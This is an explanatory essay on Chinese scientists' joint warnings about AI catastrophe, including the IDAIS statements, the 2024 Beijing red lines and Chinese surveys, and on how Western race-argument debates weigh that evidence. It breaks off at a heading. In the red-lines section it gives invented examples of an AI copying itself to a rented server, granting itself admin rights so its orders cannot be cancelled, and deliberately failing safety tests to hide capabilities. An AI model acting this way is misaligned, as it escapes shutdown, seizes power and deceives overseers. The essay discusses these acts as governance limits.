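# Chinese scientists' warnings about AI catastrophe and their use in Western debate

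## The claim that China will not restrain AI, and what a Chinese signature can show

Since 2023, several of China's most senior computer scientists have signed joint statements with Western colleagues warning that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes death or disruption on the scale of a whole society or more. It includes existential risk, the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future. Much of the worry is about loss of control, when humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Many of the statements came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that began in 2023. One, signed in Beijing in 2024, listed red lines, meaning capabilities or behaviours that no AI system should ever have or show.

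In Western debate, people who want slower or more closely regulated AI development cite these signatures against the race argument, the claim that China will never restrain itself and that Western restraint is therefore futile or dangerous. Skeptics answer that the signatures deserve less weight than they seem to, though some of their reasons are much better than others.

### The race argument and its premises

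Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote an influential version of this argument in June 2024. He argued that China could still compete and that superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). Two years later the argument had become a standard objection to regulation. In June 2026 David Sacks, an investor and former White House "AI czar", said that an "FDA for AI" could make America lose the AI race. He said the American lead was only six to nine months, so "every month counts" (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). In July a Chinese model, Kimi K3, took first place on a coding leaderboard, and Sacks warned that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules" (Axios, 2026,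 *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*). When President Trump was asked in September whether the industry should slow down, he replied that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

Statements like these conflate two claims that can be true or false separately. The first is a prediction that China would not slow down if the West did. The second is a judgment that restraint China does not match would harm the West and bring it no benefit. The Washington Examiner makes both claims in *Bernie Sanders can't and won't stop AI development, and that's good*, an editorial against a moratorium on new data centres, when it writes that an American slowdown "would not be reciprocated and would be costly". Trump's slogan, by contrast, is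 about the size of the prize and contains no prediction about China.

A Chinese scientist's signature bears mainly on the prediction that China will not restrain AI, which is one part of the case for racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct that case from four assumptions. The first is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, is feasible soon. The second is that whoever controls AGI while competitors do not gains enough superiority to dominate everyone else. The third is that a nation's security depends on who gains that superiority. The fourth is that some rival is already racing or is likely to. Only the fourth concerns the rival's conduct, and without it, they say, there is no urgent need to race.

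Whether that follows depends on what one thinks racing is worth. The two authors illustrate the race view with a table of payoffs in which two countries get 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country then does better by racing, whatever the other does. A reader who accepts those numbers should not be swayed by news that China would hold back of its own accord, since racing would then yield 4 and holding back only 3. That reader might still want a binding agreement, because 3 is better than 2, and would then need to know whether China would sign one and keep it.

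Now suppose that racing is dangerous even for a country that races alone, because it may lose control of what it builds. The lone racer's payoff might then fall from 4 to 2, and the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 (these numbers are also invented). If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. The best choice now depends on how likely China is to hold back. Chinese signatures therefore matter most to someone who already accepts that the technology is dangerous and doubts only that Beijing would reciprocate. They matter less to someone who thinks the danger is imaginary, such as Trump, who called the warnings "a hoax" in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, though even he might count the signatories as further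 experts who think the danger is real.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. According to Abiri, this belief rests on three assumptions: that a technological lead lasts, that regulation slows development significantly, and that speed without safeguards leaves a country safer on balance. He disputes all three. Against the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Sacks starts from much the same fact but concludes that there is no month to spare, whereas Abiri argues that a lead that disappears within months does not justify a permanent loss of safety. A Chinese signature cannot settle which of them is right, because that depends largely on whether AI will at some point speed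 up its own development so sharply that a few months decide everything.

Several scholars think the prediction itself has very little basis. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it is "far from clear" that the two countries are racing, and they see nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, goes further in a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). He calls the race for global dominance "a fiction" in significant regards, and says it circulates almost only in the West, often among people who profit from it.

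This is a fair objection to the claim that China is racing now, but a weaker one to the claim that China would refuse limits. A government with no plan to reach superintelligence first may still decline any agreement that caps what its companies can build. The motives of American lobbyists are no evidence of Beijing's intentions either way, but testimony from China would help.

### Why a Chinese warning surprises

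Counter-stereotypical evidence is testimony from a source that the audience expected to say the opposite. Believers in the race argument can dismiss a Western executive's call for restraint as self-interested. When Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September 2026, The Straits Times reported Sacks's reply that this smacked of "regulatory capture", an attempt by an early leader to use rules to shut out newer rivals. That objection does not fit a professor in Beijing, who sells no American model and lives in the country that supposedly does not care about the risks.

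The crudest form of the race argument holds that nobody in China worries about AI catastrophe. Few people would defend that claim, since a single sincere counterexample refutes it. But it was not absurd as a background assumption, because outsiders could not tell for most of the five years before 2024 whether Chinese scientists or policymakers shared the Western concern about extreme risks, according to *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024).

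However, whether the warning is surprising depends on what the audience expected. Someone who believes that China wants America to slow down will expect Chinese voices to recommend slowing down, so the warning will not surprise them. When two of the regular signatories were about to join a Senate panel in April 2026, Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade* described them as closely linked to the Chinese Communist Party, beneath a line about China being "desperate to use the left".

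The same person can hold both expectations without contradiction, because a government that thought the danger unreal might well be glad to see a rival frightened by it. But if the warnings were meant only for foreigners, one would expect the scientists to keep quiet about the danger at home. Sheehan, who works from Chinese-language sources, finds that leading scientists raised the subject in public talks and research papers from about 2020, well before the first IDAIS statement. This counts against the idea that the concern began as a performance for foreigners, though it doesn't rule out that somebody later found the warnings useful for that purpose.

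### Who signs, and for whom they speak

Five names recur. Andrew Yao spent thirty years at American universities, where he won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and returned to China in 2004 to teach at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Sheehan calls him perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, leads an AI research institute at Tsinghua. Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, studies technology policy rather than building AI systems, and has chaired the expert committee that advises China's science ministry on AI governance. Zeng Yi is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Fu Ying, the only career diplomat of the five, served as vice foreign minister and as ambassador in London, and took up AI and international security at Tsinghua after leaving office.

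The meetings at which they sign are a form of Track II dialogue, meaning unofficial talks between experts from two countries. Participants can explore positions that no government has approved, and their governments can disown the result, so a Track II statement commits only the people who signed it. Fu Ying's presence complicates this a little, because a former vice minister probably knows better than a computer scientist what the leadership will tolerate. Her views are therefore better evidence of official opinion, though perhaps less reliable as evidence of independent opinion.

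A university professor in China works for a public institution but signs in a personal capacity. His standing still differs from that of an American colleague. Technology executives often dominate the debate over AI policy in Washington, whereas in China, as Sheehan explains, academics tend to make up the government's advisory bodies, and ministries consult them as policy develops. So Yao or Xue has a way to reach officials but does not decide policy.

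State-backed laboratories are closer to the government, which funds them and expects results. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is one of the country's most prolific producers of technical safety research, and its director, Zhou Bowen, argued publicly in 2024 for an urgent shift of research effort towards safety. Spending money and staff time on safety is better evidence of concern than a signature, but it only shows that safety is a research priority and does not show that the laboratory is willing to stop building AI. The categories also overlap. Gao Wen directs a major AI laboratory and is also a dean at Peking University, and he is the only scientist who has led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body.

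A company's signature ought to matter a good deal because companies build the systems that any limits would apply to, but such signatures are rarer than scientists' signatures. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, signed the Beijing red lines in 2024. However, Sheehan found that China's leading AI companies published relatively little safety research and that its business leaders were less interested than American ones in shaping public debate.

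Only the Party leadership can commit the country, and it states its positions in decisions, speeches and regulations, not in scientists' letters. Its language is also harder to interpret than an English text about human extinction signed by a professor. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", including political security. For years senior leaders used a stock phrase about keeping AI *anquan*, reliable and controllable, and the context suggested that they meant national security and sovereign control over the technology.

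### Three claims that one signature might support

A Chinese scientist's signature on a warning about AI might show that some Chinese scientists are worried, that the leadership is worried, or that China would accept limits on AI if others did. Writers who cite the signatures do not always say which of these they mean, and the signatures are weaker evidence for each claim than for the one before it.

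The claim that some Chinese scientists are worried is the easiest to establish, because the signatories are reporting their own opinions. If even one of them, such as Yao, means what he signs, the claim is true. A record of similar remarks to domestic audiences over several years largely rules out insincerity.

The scientists' warnings are evidence of a worried leadership only if leaders share the scientists' view or have adopted it. Academics' advisory role makes this possible, and the signatories' continued signing suggests that the authorities do not object, but tolerating the warnings is far from agreeing with them. Even official acts leave the question open. In November 2023, China joined the British AI safety summit's declaration, which placed no new requirements on anyone. Sheehan judged that this could reflect genuine concern or simply a wish to stay involved in international discussions.

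To accept limits, Chinese leaders would also have to consider AI a greater danger than falling behind, believe that Washington would keep its side of an agreement, and be able to make their own companies and ministries comply. The available evidence on the first condition is discouraging. Chinese officials and scholars like to repeat a Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, and Sheehan thought the leadership was at least as worried about falling further behind the United States as about AI safety.

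Fear of a technology also does not automatically lead to restraint. Aschenbrenner, for example, took the danger of misaligned superintelligence seriously and concluded that America should race harder to build a lead that it could later use to work on safety, a plan that Rendall and colleagues criticise in detail. A frightened official in Beijing could reason the same way.

The inference can also fail in the other direction. China might accept limits without fearing catastrophe, for instance because a freeze would suit whichever country is behind, so the leadership's worry is not a strict precondition. But in that case China's relative position would explain its consent, and the scientists' signatures would have provided almost no evidence about it.

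### How much a statement should move an estimate

Suppose, to use an invented figure, that an American official puts the probability that China would accept limits at 20%. Prominent Chinese scientists then sign a warning. How far the official should revise that estimate depends on the probability of such a statement if China would accept limits, divided by its probability if China would not.

If the statement appears in 60% of the accepting Chinas and 30% of the refusing ones, a ratio of 2, it appears in 12 of the 20 and 24 of the 80. The official would then see the statement in 36 Chinas, 12 of which accept limits, so the estimate rises from 20% to 33%. If the statement is only 1.1 times as likely in an accepting China as in a refusing one, the estimate rises to about 22%, which would hardly justify a change of policy. At a ratio of 1, it stays at 20%.

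In odds the rule is shorter. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4; multiply by the ratio and convert back:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the statement if the claim is true ÷ probability of the statement if the claim is false)

The same statement has a different likelihood ratio for each claim people draw from it. It may well be ten times as likely if some leading scientists are worried as if none are, in which case a reader who began at 20% on that question should end at 71%. The same reader can rightly stay near 22% about the limits.

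Each discount is a reason to put the ratio nearer to 1. The simplest is that the speaker risked nothing by making the statement and would have made it whether or not he meant it. If that were strictly true, the ratio would be 1 and the statement would be worthless as evidence, but in practice it is a matter of degree. An expert committee of China's science ministry had asked in September 2021 that AI always remain under human control, so a scientist who repeated the phrase in 2023 ran little political risk. Endorsing a specific prohibition that might bind Chinese laboratories carries somewhat more risk.

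Other reasons to discount a signature count against some uses of it but not others. The signatories are an unusual group, which makes it harder to generalise from them to Chinese scientists at large but hardly affects the claim that some are worried. They also have no power to decide. This doesn't cast doubt on their sincerity, but people without power might sign the same text whatever the leadership intended. Their signatures are therefore weaker evidence that the leadership would accept limits, and the ratio for that claim moves towards 1.

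To charge that Beijing encourages such warnings to slow America down is to treat the statement as evidence against Chinese restraint, not just as weak evidence for it. If a China that meant to refuse limits were *more* likely to produce the statement, the ratio would drop below 1 and the official should become more doubtful. At a ratio of 0.8, the 20% falls to about 17%. That is a strong accusation, and it needs evidence that the warnings serve such a purpose. A signatory's job at a state university is not enough, since nearly every senior scientist in China has a similar employer, whether or not they are sincere.

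## The first signatures in 2023, and whether the signatories were typical

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that studies dangers from new technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its famous signatories, such as Elon Musk, were mostly Western, but at least two prominent Chinese scientists also signed. Zeng Yi did, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. So did Huang Tiejun, who led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory. Communications Today reported support from several experts in mainland China and Hong Kong, and a commentator in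 China Daily, the state's English-language newspaper, thought it was time to press the "suspension button" on giant AI systems.

In May the Center for AI Safety, based in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zeng signed this too, and so did Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. The statement proposed no policy, so a signatory could favour a pause, a treaty or just more research.

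Zeng went further in July, when he told the United Nations Security Council that there would be a risk of AI causing human extinction in both the short and the long term. He added that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", as quoted by MIRI, and that finding such reasons might take decades. His practical demands were more modest, among them that humans should always make the final decision on using nuclear weapons. The Party-owned newspaper Global Times published his text the next day, so the authorities evidently did not find it embarrassing, at least in English.

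Two longer texts followed in October. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi, a political scientist in Shanghai, co-wrote the first with a group that included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI. "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The version published in a journal the following year also called on governments to be ready to license exceptionally capable systems and to halt their development if necessary, SciTechDaily reported.

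The other text came from the first IDAIS meeting, held that month at Ditchley Park near Oxford. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened it with Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. FAR.AI, an American safety research organisation, ran the meeting and wrote in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) that the purpose was to prevent worst-case outcomes, up to and including human extinction. Nineteen people signed the resulting statement, which appears in English and Chinese in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Four signatories held posts in mainland China: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and HongJiang Zhang, the chairman of BAAI.

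The signatories' demands were the most specific of the year. They wanted governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, to monitor large data centres, and to require independent audits of developers. They proposed red lines that, if crossed, would trigger the immediate shutdown of a system and all its copies, and they wanted developers to satisfy regulators, during training as well as before release, that their systems would not cross them. They also repeated the call to spend a third of research budgets on safety. HongJiang Zhang chaired BAAI, which trained large models of its own, so he was asking for rules that could bind his own institution. He therefore risked a little more by signing than he would have by expressing general concern.

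In the press release, the Chinese conveners sounded milder than the Western ones. Russell said developers who could not demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Zhang spoke of investing heavily in safety research, and Yao spoke of working together as a global community. But both had signed on to the demand Russell was describing.

### What the Financial Times reported

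On the eve of the British AI safety summit, which opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November, the Financial Times reported that several Chinese academics attending had signed a warning about existential risk from AI. It named Yao as a signatory and listed the warning's proposals: an international regulatory body, compulsory registration and auditing, instant shutdown procedures, and a 30% share of research budgets for safety.

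The document was the IDAIS statement, since registration, audits, shutdown and the budget share all appear together there, along with the phrase about an existential risk to humanity "in the coming decades". The newspaper made the statement firmer in two places. It reported a call for a regulatory body, but the signatories had asked for an international "coordination process", which is much weaker. It also wrote that AI "will pose" an existential risk, while the English statement says "may pose".

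The Chinese version is closer to the newspaper on this second point, because it uses the word 将, which normally means "will". One character is weak evidence, since a translator may simply have chosen the more natural phrase. Still, the Chinese version is no gentler, though one would expect it to be if the signatories had meant the alarm only for foreigners.

Western readers who worried about AI shared the story as news that Chinese scientists accepted existential risk and wanted international regulation. This was true of the four who signed. But because the report put the Chinese academics first, readers could easily overlook that fifteen of the nineteen signatories worked elsewhere, and that the statement came from a meeting that a Western organisation had arranged at an English country house. At least one person who shared the excerpts felt the need to add that Western experts had signed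 too.

Because of its timing, the IDAIS statement could also be mistaken for Chinese government policy. That same week, a Chinese vice minister joined American and European leaders at Bletchley, and China agreed to work with them on managing AI risk collectively, as The Japan Times (2023) reported. The vice minister represented the Chinese government, while the IDAIS statement committed only its signatories. Beijing had not endorsed the mandatory audits and shutdown procedures in the statement.

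### The objection that they speak for hardly anyone

The Chinese signatories were few. Zeng took part in four of the five events of 2023, Zhang Ya-Qin in three and Yao in two. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to "a small group" of scientists in the late 2010s. The simplest argument for discounting the signatures is that they came from a handful of internationally connected academics in a country where hardly anyone else was discussing the subject.

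A list of signatures is also very weak evidence about the people who are not on it. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that China has 10,000 established AI researchers. If 1% of them fear extinction, the organisers of a meeting have 100 people to invite, and if 70% do, they have 7,000. They can find four willing signatories in either case, so the existence of four signatures has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence that the profession is worried.

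It matters, though, who the four are. Suppose there are ten scientists of Yao's standing, and they are no more likely to be worried than other researchers. If only 1% of researchers are worried, the chance that at least one of the ten is worried is about 10%. If 70% are worried, it is practically certain. A signature from someone of Yao's standing would then be about ten times as likely if 70% of researchers were worried as if 1% were. We can still discount his signature only if eminent people are much more inclined than their colleagues to worry about extinction, or at least to sign things. That is quite possible, since a Turing Award winner with decades of American friendships gets more invitations to sign than a lecturer in Chengdu and has less to lose by accepting them.

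Lao Mein (2023), a pseudonymous writer living in China, gave a much more sweeping version of the objection in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, posted to the website LessWrong in April. Lao Mein dismissed a government document as "a PR statement" and added that no one in China was talking about it. Some Western readers had taken the document as a sign that Beijing might join an AI disarmament treaty. Lao Mein does not name it, but calls it an AI guideline from Beijing that would regulate the use of data and the training of models. This would fit the draft rules on generative AI that China's internet regulator published that month. It fits less well with Lao Mein's complaint that Beijing puts out such texts after any international event, so the identification is uncertain. In any case, the document was not a scientists' statement, and only the March letter, of the five events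 of 2023, had taken place when Lao Mein wrote.

Lao Mein separately argues in the post that Chinese researchers have learned which words Western journals favour, so a remark about risk in a paper from Peking University need not mean that the country's intellectuals take the matter seriously. Lao Mein had also looked through the Chinese forums on AI safety and found mostly expatriates translating Western ideas. There was one significant organisation, Anyuan (known in English as Concordia AI), and one group doing technical work on alignment, which its founder funded himself. A follow-up in May, *AI Safety in China*, put the number of people with jobs in the field at ten to twenty, most of them foreigners and most of them effective altruists. Effective altruism is a movement for doing good as efficiently as possible, and much Western safety work grew out of it.

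One reader fairly complained that the original post offered almost no evidence, though a resident's impression is worth something when nobody has better data. Lao Mein counted a community on the Western model, with its own forums, charities and job titles. That count would miss a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who fears superintelligence but has never visited an effective altruist forum.

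Lao Mein's replies to readers also qualify this account considerably, describing a public with a shallow interest in AI safety rather than one that has never heard of it. Lao Mein wrote that AI safety "isn't even a weird concept here", and that people talk about it for a while and then mostly forget it. When Lao Mein raised the danger with colleagues, they rarely denied it. They found it interesting, said they might switch to working on it if it paid well, and went back to what they were doing.

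Lao Mein also writes in the post that China punishes odd ideas much more harshly than America does. If so, a Chinese scientist who signs a sentence about human extinction risks his reputation more than an American who signs it. His signature is then better evidence that he means it, which weakens the case for discounting it.

Some people in Washington still made this objection two years later. Thomas Mahnken, of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, told a House hearing in June 2025 that he suspected "no parallel conversation" about the risks was going on in China. He worried that America would tie itself "in knots" and so be too slow. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* (2026), an essay based largely on Chinese-language speeches and articles, quotes him as an example of an assumption common among people who do not read Chinese.

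Silence would be weak evidence of a lack of concern in any case, because the state is partly responsible for it. In The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026), Vivian Wang reports that censors have removed posts about crashes of self-driving cars and that state media have likened worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement. She suggests that officials who promote AI as a source of growth may be silencing pessimists. Her examples concern jobs and road accidents rather than extinction, and censors may well care less about professors' speculations on superintelligence than about taxi drivers' anger.

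### What the surveys found

Surveys can in principle measure how many people disagree, which a list of signatures cannot. Corvino and Li, whose own survey is discussed below, noted in 2024 that public data of this kind from China is rare. Two surveys that distinguish people who work on AI from other respondents come from research centres headed by Zeng, who as a signatory had an interest in the results.

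The earlier survey, reported in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023), ran from May to July 2021, well before ChatGPT. Of its 1,032 valid responses, about 29%, or some 300, came from AI scholars and developers, and 63 respondents held honours from the main Chinese AI and computing bodies. The survey defined "strong AI" as AI at or above human level. Of all respondents, 68% thought that strong AI would pose an existential risk to humans and 77% thought that people should develop it, so at least about 45% held both opinions.

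Among the 63 with honours the figures were much the same, at 72% and 79%. This is weak evidence against the idea that Yao and the others worry because they are eminent. Anyone could answer the questionnaire, which the researchers spread through their own social media contacts, and people who care about the future of AI were presumably more likely to do so. "Poses a risk" can also mean a chance of one in ten or one in a million. AI specialists were less convinced of the danger than other respondents, and most people in the sample did not expect strong AI within ten years.

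For the other survey, the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), Zeng and three colleagues questioned 566 people about the March letter within a week of its publication. Its results appear to be the latest published figures that show Chinese AI researchers separately. A third of all respondents wanted a six-month pause, including the few who wanted to stop work on every large model. Nearly as many opposed a pause, and a similar number thought it would achieve nothing. Support among AI researchers was a little lower, at just over 27%. Of those who worked on large models, 46% opposed a pause. This figure and the next one for the same group are consistent with a sample of only 70 people, so they could easily be several points off.

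Support for rules was much higher. More than 90% of all respondents, and 81% of those working on large models, supported a compulsory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in public-facing services. Some of this agreement was easy to give, because the question did not specify what the framework would forbid. Even so, the result suggests that Zeng and Huang took a minority position among their colleagues when they signed the pause letter, but that their belief in mandatory oversight was common. Zeng deserves credit for publishing a result showing that most respondents did not share the view in the letter he had just signed.

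A year later, Corvino and Li (2024, in *Survey*), working independently of Zeng, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University, split almost evenly between the two. They recruited on message boards open only to current students and paid each participant 3 to 20 yuan. They took their wording largely from American polls so they could compare the answers.

| | Zeng and Sun | Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence | Corvino and Li |
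|---|---|---|---|
| When | May–July 2021 | March–April 2023 | April 2024 |
| Who answered | 1,032 people, about 29% of them in AI | 566 people from various fields | 1,028 students at two elite universities |
| AI as a threat to humanity | 68% said strong AI would pose an existential risk | No percentage published | 17% agreed, 64% disagreed |
| A six-month pause | Not asked | 33% for, 31% against, 30% thought it useless | 35% for, 43% against |

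Some 80% of the students expected AI to do more good than harm. They ranked AI that departs from human intentions last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Among the students, 35% supported a pause, compared with between 58% and 61% of adults in an earlier American poll. Yet 85% of the students wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, and 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

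The 17% and Zeng and Sun's 68% could both be right, because they come from different questions. Zeng and Sun asked about strong AI, so a respondent could call it dangerous while thinking it a century away. The students were asked about AI eventually threatening the human race, and only half of them believed that AI would one day be more intelligent than people. Their question also asked how worried they were, whereas Corvino and Li report how many agreed. When the students ranked the risks of AI itself, existential risk received the second-highest number of first-place votes, after surveillance. A person can think extinction unlikely and still rank it near the top because it would be so much worse than the other risks.

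Corvino and Li acknowledge that their sample represents two universities, not the country. The students also had to give their WeChat IDs to get paid, which may have made some of them cautious in an authoritarian state. The risk of guarded answers is greatest for the questions on regulation and on cooperation with America, where the popular answer was also the government's. It seems smaller for the question about extinction, on which there was no obvious official line. The most important limit is that the respondents were students, many of them presumably studying something other than AI, so their answers are better evidence about educated young people than about the colleagues of Yao and Zhang.

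The students' optimism matches polls of the wider population. In a 2025 KPMG survey cited by The New York Times, 69% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, against 35% of Americans. China also has AI skeptics, but according to the Jamestown Foundation, their concerns include not only safety but also overhyped technology, uncoordinated deployment and effects on labour.

Western signatories would be hard to call typical either. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports an international survey of AI researchers in which only 3% named out-of-control AI as their greatest worry. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey gives a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI leads to human extinction or something similarly bad. The two findings are compatible, because a researcher can see a one in twenty chance of catastrophe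 and still worry more about disinformation. Neither result shows how Chinese researchers in particular answered. Together, though, they suggest that it is not unusual for AI researchers to take extinction seriously, even if few put it first. A skeptic who discounts Yao because his colleagues have other priorities should discount Bengio and Russell for the same reason.

### What scientists told Chinese audiences

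The claim that no conversation was taking place in China can be refuted without a survey. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes years of talks and papers by three senior figures, most in Chinese and on Chinese platforms, and many delivered to audiences with no foreigners present. The Western press has covered all three less than some of their colleagues.

In 2015 Huang Tiejun was writing about machines that might surpass the human brain. He was hopeful and expected a "superbrain" to be less narrow-minded than people, though he admitted it was too early to tell whether humanity would meet angels or devils. In 2021 he and six co-authors, including Gao Wen, the scientist who had lectured the Politburo on AI, published a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence. They traced these dangers to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and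 hardware, and a machine "consciousness" that nobody can control. They knew the Western literature, but their remedies were muddled. They recommended evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give a machine human values, then a paragraph later called the same approach extremely difficult.

His views on restraint are also unclear. He signed the March letter, and in 2025 he claimed, implausibly, that it was why OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5. In the same interview, he said he would rather speed up work on defences than restrain capabilities. Citing his signature as evidence that Chinese scientists want to slow down would therefore omit that preference.

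Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, came to the subject later. He argues for an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should advance at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. As the essay points out, some of the laboratory's recent work labelled safe design looks much like ordinary model training, and some deals with matters such as hallucinations and the efficient use of computing power. Still, the laboratory has done much of the best Chinese work on testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities.

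Zhang Bo, the oldest of the three, helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978. His main complaint about current systems is that they are neither robust nor explainable. At a conference in Wuzhen in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, he said that scientists had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was thinking of algorithmic bias and deepfake fraud, and he dismissed the idea that people might use AI to create weapons. On other occasions he has warned of catastrophic consequences if machines develop a "subjective consciousness", and said that humans will lose control of machines that surpass them. He is chief scientist of a company that sells security for AI systems, so he has a commercial reason to stress such problems.

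These records add to the evidence that the worry was not a show for foreigners. The essay remarks that a deception would have been incompetent, since its main effect was to shape public opinion inside China. It takes more seriously the suspicion that some Chinese experts may speak about safety because doing so places them in a global class of farsighted scientists. This would apply most to people who took up the subject recently and have done little work on it. It applies much less to Huang, who was writing about the possibility of superhuman machines years before the subject was fashionable.

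It is harder to say how far the three represent other Chinese scientists. They were chosen for the essay because they were among the most vocal, so, as with the IDAIS signatories, we can't use them to estimate what percentage of Chinese scientists share their view. But they were the heads of the main state-backed laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai and one of the founders of the field, and all three had told Chinese listeners that advanced AI could be dangerous. A young researcher in either city would have heard the idea from people with influence over careers and budgets, and would have had little reason to think of it as an odd foreign notion.

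Hearing the idea did not necessarily change what researchers worked on. Huang has called for investing as much in dealing with the risks as in development, but doubted that this would ever happen. It apparently did not happen at BAAI, the laboratory he led, which according to the essay has not been a major producer of AI safety research.

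## The red lines agreed in Beijing and the Venice statement, 2024

At Ditchley Park in 2023, the IDAIS signatories asked for red lines without specifying them. They met again in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 and wrote down five. At a third meeting, in Venice that September, participants worked on how governments could enforce them.

### The five red lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) opens by warning that unsafe AI "may pose catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". The signatories called their list non-exhaustive and gave no examples of a breach, so the examples here are invented.

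The line on autonomous replication or improvement rules out any system that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. A system would breach this line if it could rent a server and install a copy of itself there, so that switching off the original would not stop the copy. A system that could build a successor at least as capable as itself without human help would also breach it. Engineers who use AI to write parts of their next model stay within the line as long as people approve the work and the system could not do it without them.

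The red line on power seeking forbids AI systems to "take actions to unduly increase" their power and influence. A purchasing assistant would cross it by giving itself administrator rights over a company's computers so that nobody could cancel its orders. The word "unduly" is there because any useful assistant needs some access to do its job.

The signatories wrote that no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. A chatbot that got a chemistry student past the main obstacles to making a nerve agent would cross this red line, even though it only did what its user asked. The line is therefore more about human misuse than loss of control.

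The red line on cyberattacks applies to systems that can, on their own, carry out attacks causing serious financial losses or equivalent harm. An agent that could break into a bank's network and empty the accounts would cross it, but a chatbot that could only help a criminal improve malicious code would not, because a person would still be running the attack.

The red line on deception is that no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines. For instance, a model might recognise a safety test and deliberately fail the questions about nerve agents so that the testers think it harmless. An ordinary falsehood told to a customer is not a breach. The other lines depend on this one, since regulators cannot enforce a limit on a system that can hide its capabilities.

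The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system is *able* to do, whether or not it ever does so. This makes them strict, since a laboratory could keep a model on isolated computers, never let it attack anything, and still be in breach. It also makes compliance hard to prove, because a model that fails to break into a test network may only have lacked the right instructions.

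### How governments were to keep systems from crossing them

The signatories wanted governments to immediately start registering models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability. Registration would show a government which advanced systems existed within its borders and let it stop dangerous ones from being distributed or run. Developers would have to demonstrate convincingly that a system would not cross a red line, for instance by rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. They also repeated their earlier call for developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

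Under the most interesting measure, national regulators would adopt requirements aligned with a global standard, and a country whose rules failed an international audit against that standard would lose access to global markets. This addresses the race argument directly, because it penalizes countries that refuse to hold back. The penalty would matter to a country that hoped to sell its AI abroad, but much less to a government that wanted superintelligence for military dominance and did not care about exports.

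The demand for an international audit is also the hardest to explain as Chinese professors telling their government what it wanted to hear. An audit would let outsiders judge whether Beijing's regulation was good enough, and a scientist who only wanted to please officials would have no obvious reason to ask for that.

### Who signed, and who paid

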